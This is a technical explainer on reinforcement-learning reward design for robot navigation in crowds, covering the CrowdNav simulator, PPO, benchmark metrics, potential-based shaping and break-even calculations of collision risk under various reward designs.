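# Reinforcement learning for robot navigation near people: how shaped rewards and safety constraints interact

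## The navigation task, the simulator and the measures

Social navigation is the problem of getting a mobile robot to its goal through a space where people walk, without hitting them or getting in their way. Museum guides were the first robots to do this in public. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) traces the field back to RHINO in Germany and MINERVA in the United States in the late 1990s. Since about 2017, many researchers have used reinforcement learning instead of writing the robot's rules of movement by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program learns these rules by trial and error in a simulator.

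A delivery robot crossing a busy station hall may have a dozen people within range of its sensors. It doesn't know where any of them is heading, and it has to pick a new speed and direction several times a second. Even if it crosses without touching anyone, it can behave rudely by cutting in front of a traveller who then has to break step, or by driving between two people in conversation. Kabir and Mysorewala's survey lists comfort, legibility (whether people can tell what the robot is about to do) and politeness alongside safety as requirements for robots near people. Researchers can easily count collisions, but they have to use proxies for rudeness, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from those proxies.

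### The task as a reinforcement-learning problem

The simulator runs in short time steps. At each step the robot is in a *state*, which is all the information available to the program. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses a state made up of the robot's own position, velocity, heading, radius, maximum speed and goal, plus the position of each person in sensor range and a forecast of that person's next five positions. The state does not include people's goals, which would also be unknown in the station hall. The robot then takes an *action*, a velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ for the next step. Everyone moves, and the simulator returns a *reward*, a single number that is positive for reaching the goal or getting nearer to it and negative for a collision and, in most designs, for coming too close to someone. An *episode*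 ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits a person or runs out of time.

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to its next velocity. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025) use 0.99 in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, so a reward fifty steps away counts for about 60 per cent of its full value. With 0.9, it would count for half of one per cent, and the robot would have almost no reason to start a detour early.

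Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, a little at a time, in whatever direction raises the return. In outline:

1. Run the current policy in many copies of the simulator at once and record what happens. The policy is a neural network whose output is a mean velocity and a spread around it. The robot draws its action from that distribution, so it tries slightly different moves in similar situations.
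2. Train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return that the policy usually earns from each state. The difference between what followed an action and what the critic estimated is the action's *advantage*, $\hat{A}$. A positive advantage means that the move turned out better than usual.
3. Change the policy's weights so that moves with a positive advantage become more probable and moves with a negative one less probable.
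4. Throw the recordings away, collect new ones with the changed policy, and repeat.

The "proximal" part concerns step 3. The advantages are noisy estimates, and one large change based on a bad batch can wreck a policy that took hours to train. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of each recorded action and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

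Zhou and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the objective gives no further credit for making a good move more than 1.2 times as probable as before, or a bad move less than 0.8 times as probable. In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a much smaller ε of 0.08 and run 128 simulators in parallel. All three groups train for 20 million steps. Yao and colleagues switch off the random spread in tests, so the robot takes its preferred velocity.

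### CrowdNav and its pedestrians

Nearly all of this work uses CrowdNav, a Python simulator that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) wrote for *Crowd-Robot Interaction* and released with their code. In their own test, people start on a circle of 4 m radius and walk to the opposite side. Liu and colleagues made this test harder by putting up to 20 people in a 12 m by 12 m square, and papers from 2024 onwards generally use this denser version.

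In the SoNIC experiments, the robot is a disc of 0.2 m radius with a top speed of 1 m/s. The 20 people are larger discs, 0.3 to 0.5 m in radius, with top speeds drawn between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, so many of them can outpace the robot. There is about one person per 7 square metres. The goal lies 8 to 12 m from the start. The trip would take 8 to 12 seconds in an empty hall, so the 50-second time limit leaves ample time for detours and waiting. Every five time steps, each person has a 50 per cent chance of switching to a new goal, and the resulting sudden turns are hard for any method to forecast.

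Both the robot and the people are *holonomic*, meaning they can move in any direction without turning first, and they reach their chosen velocity instantly. The square has no walls, doors or furniture. Liu and colleagues call their simulated people far from realistic. The "CrowdNav" test also varies between papers. Zhou and colleagues put their 20 people on a circle of 6 m radius and allow only 30 seconds, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those from SoNIC.

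Researchers usually simulate the people with one of two rules. In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), from Jur van den Berg and colleagues, a walker works out which of its own velocities would soon lead to a collision with each neighbour if that neighbour kept going as before. It rules out just enough velocities to make half of the change needed to avoid the collision, assuming that the neighbour will make the other half. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the one it originally wanted. The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, treats walkers more like charged particles. Each walker is attracted to its goal and repelled by other people, and the sum of these forces determines how it speeds up or turns. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted both kinds of crowd in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty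 Handling*, a follow-up to SoNIC, and found that ORCA walkers turn more sharply and pass each other at smaller distances. Researchers normally train policies in ORCA crowds, then use the social force model to test whether a policy copes with people who move differently.

Whether the simulated people react to the robot affects everything a policy learns in the simulator. When the robot is *visible*, people apply the same avoidance rule to it as to one another. When it is *invisible*, they avoid only each other. Chen and colleagues introduced both settings, and regarded the visible one as more realistic and the invisible one as a clean test of whether the robot can anticipate people. Liu and colleagues trained with an invisible robot because, if simulated people always make way, the highest-reward policy may be to drive straight at them and let them scatter. The invisible robot has since become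 the usual choice for training, and policies trained with a visible one do badly when people stop making way.

Papers also steer the robot with each walking rule, ORCA or social force, as a baseline. An ORCA robot makes only half of the swerve needed to avoid a person because it assumes the person will make the other half, but people in the invisible setting do not react to the robot. In the SoNIC tests in this setting, the ORCA robot reached the goal in 68 per cent of episodes and collided in 28 per cent. The social force robot collided in 21 per cent and ran out of time in 63 per cent.

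### What the benchmark counts

Papers that use the dense version of CrowdNav report largely the same seven measures. The definitions below come from the two papers by Yao and colleagues.

| Measure | Definition | Episodes included |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal within 50 s | All |
| Collision rate | Share of episodes with a collision | All |
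| Timeout rate | Share of episodes in which the robot neither arrives nor collides before the limit | All |
| Navigation time | Mean time to the goal, in seconds | Successful ones only |
| Path length | Mean distance travelled, in metres | All |
| Intrusion time ratio | Share of time steps in which the robot overlaps a place where a person will actually be within the next five steps | All |
| Social distance | Mean distance to the nearest person at the moments of intrusion, in metres | Those with an intrusion |

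The first three add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding. A timeout usually means that the robot has frozen, stopping or dithering because every way forward looks unsafe. Zhou and colleagues interpret the timeout figure this way.

Navigation time needs more careful reading because it leaves out failures, so a method that completes only the easy episodes looks fast. In one extreme case in the 2025 paper, a test where pedestrians walk in tight groups, the social force robot has the best navigation time, 9.4 seconds, while the next fastest method needs 14.9. But the robot collided in 97 per cent of the episodes. Its time comes from the remaining 32 of 1,250 runs (2.6 per cent), in which presumably nobody stood in its way.

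Yao and colleagues average path length over all episodes, so a crash after three metres misleadingly lowers the average. Liu and colleagues include only successful episodes, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be compared. Liu and colleagues' best policy covers an average of 21.3 m in 15.0 s, or 1.4 m/s, although the robot's stated top speed is 1 m/s. It is safest to compare times and lengths only within a single table and not to calculate physical speeds from them.

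The last two measures stand in for courtesy. The intrusion time ratio uses the positions that people later occupy, as recorded in the simulator, rather than the robot's forecasts. It therefore detects when a robot cuts across someone's path, even if the two never come close to touching. It works best when the robot is invisible to people, so that they don't react to it. If they do react, someone who jumps aside has a recorded future path that no longer overlaps the robot, and the ratio understates the intrusion.

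Social distance is harder to interpret because it is averaged only over the moments when an intrusion is happening. A policy can therefore improve its average by adding many mild intrusions to a few bad ones. The values in SoNIC's main test range from 0.39 to 0.50 m. These must be gaps between bodies, not between centres, because the centres of the robot and even the slimmest person are 0.5 m apart when they touch.

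Small differences may also be luck. Liu and colleagues tested each policy on 500 episodes and got success rates of 89 per cent with a learned forecaster and 87 per cent with a simple straight-line one. That is a difference of ten episodes, and chance alone moves a rate like that by a point or two. Yao and colleagues use 1,250 test episodes and repeat the training with three random seeds, which gives a better idea of the noise.

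The courtesy measures draw on the older notion of *personal space*, the area around the body that people treat as their own. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the word *proxemics* in the 1960s for the study of the distances people keep, which depend on who the other person is and what the two are doing. Navigation research mostly reduces this to a circle with a fixed margin, and researchers disagree on the margin. Chen and colleagues treat a gap under 0.2 m as uncomfortable, Yao and colleagues add 0.25 m around each person's current position, and Zhou and colleagues count any approach within 0.5 m. A robot that passes at 0.3 m therefore meets the first two standards but fails the third. None of the three detects whether a robot has driven between people who are talking to each other.

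### From CADRL to CrowdNav++

The learned policies in current comparisons descend from CADRL, which Yu Fan Chen, Miao Liu, Michael Everett and Jonathan How presented in 2017. CADRL learned to deal with one other agent at a time. According to Changan Chen and colleagues, in a crowd it rated each possible move by considering only the neighbour for whom that move would turn out worst, then took the move with the best rating. In 2018, Everett and co-workers replaced this method with a recurrent network that read in the neighbours one by one, the nearest last. Changan Chen and colleagues' 2019 policy used *attention*, in which the network learns a weight for each person and uses the weights to summarise the crowd. Somebody far off but walking fast towards the robot can therefore count for more than somebody close by who is walking away. The policy started by imitating 3,000 episodes of ORCA and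 chose among 80 fixed velocities. CrowdNav++, published by Shuijing Liu and colleagues in 2023, can take any velocity up to the limit. It has a separate attention stage for how people affect one another, and it uses forecasts of where they will be. On the harder of Liu and colleagues' tests, where people change their goals, the learned forecasts and the penalty for driving into the forecast positions together raised the success rate from 67 to 89 per cent. SoNIC uses nearly the same attention network as CrowdNav++ but changes what the robot learns from.

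## What a shaped reward contains and what each term does

Two robots with the same neural network can learn to drive very differently if their rewards differ. The simplest reward for this task is positive when the robot reaches its goal, negative when it collides, and zero at every other step. A robot learns slowly from this reward because at first it moves almost at random and rarely reaches a goal 10 m away. Designers therefore add terms that give feedback along the way, and the result is called a *shaped* reward. Some of these terms only speed up learning, while others change which behaviour scores best, either on purpose, as with a penalty for crowding people, or by accident.

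### The standard reward and a later version

For years the usual reward in this field had four cases. With $d$ for the gap in metres between the robot's body and the nearest person's, and $\Delta t$ for the length of a time step in seconds, it is

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{at the goal}\\ -0.25 & \text{in a collision}\\ -(0.2-d)\,\Delta t/2 & \text{if } 0<d<0.2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

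In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) still use the closeness penalty in this form, with steps of 0.25 s. They subtract 0.5 for hitting a person, and add small terms that reward progress and penalize fast turning. A robot that drives for one second with a gap of 0.1 m loses 0.05 to the closeness penalty, a twentieth of the reward for arriving, while a robot with a gap of 0.2 m loses nothing.

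The "standard" closeness penalty varies between papers. *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2025) uses the CADRL reward as its baseline and gives the penalty as $-0.1+d/2$. This is the same linear function without the factor $\Delta t$. With steps of 0.25 s, it is four times as steep, and the total penalty for a second at 0.1 m is 0.2.

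Under this reward, only discounting favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, waiting one second (four steps) reduces the value of arriving by about 4 per cent.

Liu and colleagues changed the proportions. Their robot gets +10 at the goal and −20 for a collision. At every other step it gets 2 × the distance it has gained towards the goal, minus a penalty for entering people's predicted positions. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so only the ratios matter. The collision penalty was a quarter of the goal reward in the older design and is twice the goal reward in the newer one. A robot that starts 10 m from the goal collects about 20 for progress before discounting, which is double the reward for arriving. Most of its reward on a successful trip therefore comes from shaping, so it matters a good deal whether that shaping changes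 the best policy.

### Terms that cancel and terms that don't

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell settled in 1999 which extra terms are harmless. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state. On every step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, add

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The theorem is that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the extra terms over an episode of $T$ steps, each with its discount:

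$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is fixed before the robot moves. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra term without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. If a designer can't write down how a crowd moves, no other form is guaranteed in general to preserve the best policy.

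The progress reward looks like potential-based shaping, and Soualhi and other designers often call it that, but it lacks the γ. Let $d$ now stand for the distance to the goal before the step and $d'$ for the distance after it, and take $\Phi=-k\times$ distance. Then

$$F=kd-\gamma kd'=k(d-d')+k(1-\gamma)d',$$

and so

$$k(d-d')=F-k(1-\gamma)d'.$$

The plain progress reward on the left equals a harmless part, $F$, minus a penalty at each step proportional to the remaining distance to the goal. With $k=2$ and γ = 0.99, that penalty is 0.2 per step at 10 m from the goal and 0.02 at 1 m. It comes from discounting, because a robot that stands still loses no progress but delays all its future progress rewards. Waiting for one second 5 m from the goal therefore reduces its return by about 0.4, on top of the roughly 0.3 it loses because the +10 arrives later. A designer who adds the progress term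 to speed up learning thus also more than doubles what the robot loses by waiting for somebody to pass.

The condition on the final state matters too, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not cancel. At the goal this term is near zero because the distance is. If the robot hits someone 5 m short of the goal, the term is −10 before discounting, which raises the total collision penalty from 20 to as much as 30. To restore the guarantee, the designer would have to set Φ to zero at collisions as well, which means giving the robot a reward of 10 at the moment it hits somebody. The robot had collected only half of its progress reward, and the extra 10 brings it level with a robot that collected all of it, so the two differ only by the rewards for arriving and colliding. In practice, designers usually drop the running terms on the last step and give only the fixed reward for the outcome, so the leftover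 term remains and, with this potential, makes the collision penalty larger.

The theorem also assumes that the policy sees the whole state, whereas a robot in a crowd can't see people's goals and often can't see the people behind other people. The sum above still cancels, because the cancellation doesn't depend on what the robot observes. But during training, the critic, the network that estimates future returns, can account for a potential exactly only if the robot's observations determine it. Distance to the goal meets this condition, but a potential that depends on which way people are heading doesn't if the sensors only report positions. Changes in that potential then add noise to the advantage estimates. Finally, the theorem is about the best policy, which PPO may not have found when the training budget runs out.

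The closeness penalty depends on where the robot is, not on the change since the last step, so it isn't potential-based. A robot that enters the 0.2 m zone doesn't recover the penalty when it leaves, and the total penalty doubles if it stays twice as long. Designers want this penalty to change the best policy from the shortest path without a collision to one with some clearance. The weight they choose determines how much clearance the robot keeps and how much longer it takes. With a low weight, squeezing past someone can still give a higher total reward.

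### Speed, yielding and relative motion

A penalty on the gap alone is the same for a robot that creeps past somebody's back and one that shoots across their path. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, make the charge depend on the robot's speed $v$. Their comfort term at each step is

$$-0.15\sum_i\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_i}{0.5}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\Big),$$

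where $d_i$ is the distance to the centre of person $i$. The same intrusion costs twice as much at top speed as at a standstill. But their simulated bodies have a radius of 0.4 m, so on this definition the term only sets in when robot and person are practically in contact.

A separate yielding term acts earlier, when somebody is within 1.5 m of the robot and less than 45° off its heading. An urgency $u$ rises from 0 at the edge of this zone to 1 at the robot's centre. A robot moving at 0.1 m/s or less gains $0.1u$ per step, and a faster one loses $0.1uv$. The robot also loses its usual speed bonus while anyone is in the zone.

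Because the term rewards stopping, the robot can exploit it by standing still. If it stands 0.75 m in front of someone who isn't moving, it gains 0.05 per step and loses 0.02 to the time penalty, for a net gain of 0.03. The PPO policy ran out of time in only 0.7 per cent of test episodes, so it doesn't seem to have exploited this, perhaps because most simulated people soon walk on.

Vaglio and colleagues also vary the collision penalty by blame. The penalty is 50 if the robot was moving and the person was in the front zone, and 3.5 otherwise. A stationary robot that somebody walks into therefore gets the smaller penalty, but so does a moving robot that sideswipes a person 50° off its heading. That smaller penalty is less than the penalty of 9 for running out of time.

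They didn't remove the terms one at a time, so the contribution of the yielding term is unknown. They trained the same network on the same reward with three different algorithms, and measured how often the robot had stopped when someone was in the zone. It had stopped 32 per cent of the time with PPO, 15 per cent with soft actor-critic and 5 per cent with truncated quantile critics, so the reward formula alone predicts a robot's behaviour poorly. However, the measure also counts freezing as yielding. The dynamic window approach, a conventional planner, scored 64.5 per cent but ran out of time in a fifth of its episodes.

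Maddumage and colleagues use the motion of robot and person relative to each other. Let $v$ now be the person's speed relative to the robot, $x$ the robot's position ahead of the person along the direction of that relative motion, and $y$ its position to the side. For a robot ahead of the person ($x\ge0$), the penalty follows

$$R=A\exp\!\Big(-c\big[(v+1)^{-1.8}x^2+(v+1)^{0.2}y^2\big]\Big),$$

with $A$ negative. Behind the person, both squares get the factor $(v+1)^{0.2}$. If the two aren't moving relative to each other, the zone is a circle with the usual 0.2 m margin. At a relative speed of 1.5 m/s it reaches 2.3 times as far ahead, measured between centres, and about 9 per cent less far to the sides and behind. The robot pays only for the person with the worst value.

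They trained four older methods among 5 people with either the standard closeness penalty or this one, then tested them with up to 20 people, on 500 episodes for each crowd size. With 20 people, the success rate of Changan Chen's attention policy rose from 44 to 59 per cent, and that of a recurrent-network policy rose from 34 to 42. CADRL's rate barely changed (32 to 34), and that of SOADRL, which has an extra input for static obstacles, fell from 34 to 25. Although the recurrent policy reached more goals, its average time to collision got slightly shorter, so it had a little less margin.

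### Facing direction and proxemic zones

People mind a robot in front of them more than one behind. Kou, Gu and colleagues, in *RLSLM*, build this into the reward with a discomfort field that psychologists had fitted to laboratory experiments. For each person, the field at distance $d$ is

$$F=\frac{I_{\text{agent}}\,I_{\text{person}}}{d^2},\qquad I=m\max(0,\cos\theta)+n+c\,I_{\text{body}},$$

where θ is the angle between the direction someone faces and the line to the other, and $I_{\text{body}}$ allows for the elliptical shape of a human body. Kou and colleagues divide the field by a constant and cap the result at 1. With their fitted values, the person's part of the field is between 1.4 and 1.5 times as strong in front as behind. (They print the field with a plus sign in the reward, but it can only work as a penalty with a minus.)

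In their ablation, which used 42 scenes with one standing person, the agent passed in front of the person 5 times when trained with the full field and 23 times when trained without the part that depends on facing direction. The agent took the shortest path when the weight of the whole field was zero, made wider detours at 0.5 and 1, and became overcautious at 2. Volunteers in virtual reality preferred the agent's paths to those of two rule-based planners. None of these scenes included a walking person.

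The progress term in this reward also shows how much the discount factor matters. Kou and colleagues use γ = 0.9 and give a reward of 1 for each 0.45 m gained. By the derivation above, the penalty at 10 m from the goal is 2.2 per step, more than four times the maximum penalty for one person's discomfort at their chosen weight of 0.5.

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, start from Hall's four interpersonal zones. Around each person they add up four bell curves,

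$$\phi(d)=\sum_k A_k\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(d-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\Big),$$

which peak at 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m for the intimate, personal, social and public zones, with heights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. They sum the fields of everyone in range and squash the total to below 1. The cost $C$ is a weighted average of this map over a disc of 5 m radius around the robot, and the reward term is minus the change in cost, $-15(C'-C)$.

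The weighting is broad, with a standard deviation of 3.3 m. A point 1 m from the robot counts 96 per cent as much as the robot's own position, so $C$ measures how crowded the surrounding area is more than how close the nearest person is. This is consistent with the paths plotted by Soualhi and colleagues, where the robot takes a wide route around the crowded centre.

This term has the same structure as the progress reward. With $\Phi=-15C$ and γ = 0.99, it equals potential-based shaping minus $0.15C'$ per step. Most of it cancels over an episode. Only the small per-step penalty for being in a crowd and the amount left over when an episode ends near people can change the best policy. If the term still has a large effect on behaviour, much of that effect probably comes from how it guides training. Soualhi and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a smooth signal at every step makes learning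 easier.

They compared four rewards that differ only in the social term: none, Nishimura and Yonetani's distance-based term from 2020, Maddumage and colleagues' relative-velocity term, and their own. They trained two networks, Liu and colleagues' attention network (AttnGraph) and MultiSoc, in CrowdNav with 15 people, and repeated each training run with three random seeds. The table gives the success rate and the average closest distance to a person in successful episodes.

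| Network and scene | No social term | Distance | Relative velocity | Proxemic zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, circle | 83%, 0.48 m | 81%, 0.53 m | 86%, 0.55 m | 87%, 0.65 m |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 72%, 0.16 m | 67%, 0.34 m | 59%, 0.35 m | 74%, 0.67 m |
| MultiSoc, circle | 88%, 0.48 m | 81%, 0.46 m | 85%, 0.55 m | 89%, 0.58 m |
| MultiSoc, corridor | 60%, 0.19 m | 66%, 0.35 m | 77%, 0.61 m | 80%, 0.71 m |

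The proxemic term gave the widest clearance every time. Its lead over no social term was far larger than the spread between seeds, but with MultiSoc its lead over the relative-velocity term was only about as large as that spread. The proxemic term lengthened trips by half a second to two seconds compared with no social term. Its effect on success is less certain, because three of the four gains over no social term were 1 to 4 points, about the size of the spread between seeds. Only the 20-point gain for MultiSoc in the corridor was clearly larger. Collisions remained common, at 10 to 23 per cent. When Soualhi and colleagues raised the weight on the proxemic term, clearance kept growing but the success rate eventually fell, because the robot began to avoid gaps it could have used.

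The relative-velocity column shows that testing a reward term on one network is not enough to judge it. In the same corridor, the term raised MultiSoc's success rate by 17 points and lowered AttnGraph's by 13.

Soualhi and colleagues also tried stretching the field in the direction each person was walking, and got worse results than with round fields. AttnGraph's robot spent 11.7 per cent of its time within 0.45 m of somebody with the stretched field and 6.6 per cent with the round one. It didn't learn to avoid people's fronts, where about half of its intrusions occurred with either field. This seems to contradict Kou and colleagues' ablation, but differences between the set-ups could explain it. Kou's agent is given the direction each person faces, and the people stand still. Soualhi's robot is given only positions and must infer walking directions from how they change, among 15 people who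 keep turning. The stretched field is therefore a potential that the robot's current observation doesn't determine, and shaping with such a potential adds noise. Kou and colleagues' reward also penalises discomfort itself, while Soualhi and colleagues' reward depends on changes in discomfort, which largely cancel out.

### A learned discomfort score

All these formulas leave out much of what makes a robot rude, such as driving between two people who are talking. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *SocNavGym*, replace the hand-written penalty with a model of human opinion. SocNavGym is a simulator with walls, furniture, standing groups and people who interact with each other or with objects. Its reward can include SNGNN-v2, a graph neural network that two members of the SocNavGym team had earlier trained, with a colleague, on people's ratings of navigation scenes. The network's score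 runs from 1 for no disturbance to 0 for extreme disturbance, and the penalty at each step is

$$P=(\text{SNGNN}-1)\,\delta,$$

where δ is a weight that the designer sets.

Kapoor and colleagues trained one robot with this penalty and another with a hand-written penalty that starts 0.6 m from a person. They tested each on 100 episodes in three settings. The first has a single pedestrian. The second has a standing group of three, a moving group of three and one more person who may use a laptop. The third has the same people, but the moving group can form and break up.

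| Setting | Collisions, hand-written | Collisions, learned | Timeouts, hand-written | Timeouts, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 9% | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| Groups | 2% | 12% | 50% | 8% |
| Changing groups | 13% | 1% | 53% | 4% |

In the two settings with groups, the learned penalty nearly eliminated timeouts, and the robot stayed about 0.4 m farther from the closest person. But the collision rate rose sixfold in one of these settings and fell almost to zero in the other, although the two are very similar. Kapoor and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance variation in training may explain much of this difference. Their largest gain, a drop of about three quarters in total discomfort in both group settings, is measured by the SNGNN score, which one of the two robots was trained to improve.

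The two rewards also differ in when they include progress. The hand-written reward includes it only when the robot is more than 0.6 m from everybody, while the learned version combines progress and discomfort at every step. With the hand-written reward, the robot gets no reward for moving forward in a crowd, which may be why half of its episodes timed out. The cutoff also keeps gains and losses in progress from cancelling, because the robot loses no progress reward when it gives up ground near a person but is rewarded again for regaining that ground in the open. A fair test of the learned score would have kept the progress term the same in both rewards.

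### Rewards learned from comparisons and demonstrations

Designers can also try to learn the whole reward. In preference learning, a judge compares two short stretches of driving and says which is better, and a network learns a reward that agrees with the judgements. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model. If the stretches have total learned rewards $R_0$ and $R_1$, the probability that the judge prefers the second is

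$$P=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}},$$

and training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the labels.

*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to crowd navigation but replaces the human judge with a set of rules. If only one of the two stretches contains a collision, the other is preferred by 0.9 to 0.1. Otherwise the stretch with more progress towards the goal is preferred by 0.7 to 0.3, with a correction for the share of time the robot spent in people's danger zones. The correction is 0.1 times a hyperbolic tangent and can't exceed 0.08. A stretch that gets one centimetre further is therefore preferred by at least 0.62 to 0.38, even if the robot spent all of it in danger zones and none of the other stretch in them.

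Chen, Fu and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid designing rewards by hand. The designer no longer has to set a reward value for every step, but still decides what counts as danger and that any progress ranks above it. The method does not use pedestrians' opinions at any stage.

Demonstrations bring in human behaviour more directly. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Social Navigation from Positive and Negative Demonstrations and Rule-Based Specifications*, collect examples of good driving, labelled +1, and bad driving, labelled −1. They then fit a smooth reward that is high for situations and actions resembling the good examples and low for those resembling the bad ones. In their synthetic test, good examples alone taught the system which corridors were passable, and adding bad examples lowered the reward near people.

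Kim and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations but still found hand-written terms necessary, and their paths had more clearance once they added them. Their controller simulates 120 combinations of speed and turning rate three seconds ahead, scores each by the learned reward plus a goal term and a clearance term, and takes the best. A smaller network then learns to copy the controller's choices. This isn't strictly reinforcement learning, but the reward raises the same design questions. The weights follow a fixed schedule. Over a trip, the learned reward's weight falls from 2 to 0 and the goal term's rises from 0 to 2, with both at 1 halfway, while the clearance term's weight stays at 1. The learned reward therefore counts for less as the robot approaches its goal, regardless of how many people are there.

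## Why a correctly optimised reward can favour unsafe or awkward moves

A robot that squeezes past somebody may have optimised its reward correctly. The policy with the highest expected return incurs a penalty whenever the move gains more reward than the penalty subtracts. With the standard reward, saving a single second can be enough to outweigh the penalty.

### A break-even calculation

For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s is 5 s from its goal, and a person is standing beside the direct route. The robot can drive past the person with a gap of 0.1 m, which takes 1 s, or go around them and arrive at the goal 1 s later.

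The robot earns a reward of +1 for reaching its goal, before discounting. Chen and colleagues discount this by $0.9^{tv}$, where $t$ is the elapsed time in seconds and $v$ is the robot's preferred speed in m/s, so at 1 m/s the reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each second the robot takes. Their results are consistent with this rate. In their test without a closeness penalty, the best policy reached every goal, taking 10.46 s on average, and its average reward was 0.342, close to $0.9^{10.46} \approx 0.33$.

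- The direct route is worth $0.9^5=0.590$ and the detour $0.9^6=0.531$, so the detour loses 0.059.
- One second at a gap of 0.1 m costs $(0.2-0.1)/2=0.05$.

Intruding on the person's space reduces the robot's return less than a detour would, so under the best policy the robot drives past. Meeting a walker head-on reduces the return even less, because at a combined speed of 2 m/s the robot is inside the 0.2 m zone for only about 0.4 s.

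The result depends on which form of the closeness penalty applies. Chen and colleagues print a steeper form, without the factor $\Delta t$, under which the robot would go round. Van Der Meer and colleagues include the factor and attribute that form to the same paper. Chen and colleagues' own results fit the version with the factor better. In their test with a visible robot, CADRL spent a tenth of its 10.8 s trips, or about four steps, within 0.2 m of somebody. At a gap of 0.1 m, the steeper penalty would have lowered its average reward by about 0.1 after discounting. The reported average, 0.291, is at most about 0.02 below the reward from arrivals and collisions alone. Even the steeper penalty only moves the break-even point, since a second at 0.18 m reduces the reward by 0.04 and passing close again gives a higher return than going round.

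The same reasoning applies to the risk of a collision. Let $V$ be the discounted value of arriving by the direct route, $L$ the loss from the detour and $C$ the collision penalty. Suppose that the detour is free of risk, that the direct route ends in an immediate collision with probability $p$, and that there is no closeness penalty. The direct route is then the better choice as long as

$$(1-p)V-pC>V-L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{L}{V+C}.$$

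With the standard values, this break-even risk is 0.059/(0.590 + 0.25), or about 7 per cent, so a robot that follows the best policy will accept a one-in-fifteen chance of hitting somebody to save one second. If the direct route also means spending a second 0.1 m from a person, the closeness penalty cancels most of the gain and the acceptable risk falls to about 1 per cent. Under Liu and colleagues' later reward, the break-even risk for the same one-second detour is about 2 per cent.

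Chen and colleagues' results include an example of this trade between safety and speed. They gave ORCA an extra margin of 0.1 m, and by design it never collided with anyone or came within 0.2 m of them. It took 12.3 s on average. CADRL took 10.8 s and hit somebody in 3 per cent of episodes, yet it earned a higher average reward, 0.291 against 0.284. That difference is small enough to be chance, but even roughly equal rewards would not reflect how much safer ORCA was.

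The decision also depends on factors unrelated to the person in the way, such as how close the robot is to its goal. A one-second detour always reduces $V$ by a tenth, and $V$ grows as the robot approaches the goal. Ten seconds from the goal, the detour reduces $V$ by 0.035 and the robot goes round. Within about 7 s of the goal, it squeezes past. The discount factor matters as much. With γ = 0.99 per 0.25 s step, the value Zhou and colleagues use, a detour 5 s from the goal reduces $V$ by only 0.032, and the same robot with the same penalties goes round.

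### What a larger collision penalty does

The obvious remedy is a larger collision penalty. The table repeats the calculation for the robot 5 s from its goal and also compares moving with standing still. Under the standard reward, standing still earns nothing as long as nobody comes too close, so moving is better when $p<V/(V+C)$.

| Collision penalty | Highest risk worth taking to save one second | Highest risk at which moving beats standing still |
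|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (standard) | 7.0% | 70% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 25 | 0.23% | 2.3% |

Making the collision penalty ten times larger reduces the acceptable risk of collision by a factor of less than four, because a robot that collides also loses its reward for arriving. In the standard design, that loss is more than twice the original penalty.

The last column is always ten times the middle one, because the detour loses a tenth of $V$ and giving up loses all of it. A single weight therefore sets the values in both columns. A designer who wants the robot not to take a 0.1 per cent risk to save a second needs a penalty of about 58. The robot will then stand still whenever every way forward carries a risk above 1 per cent, which in a dense crowd could be most of the time.

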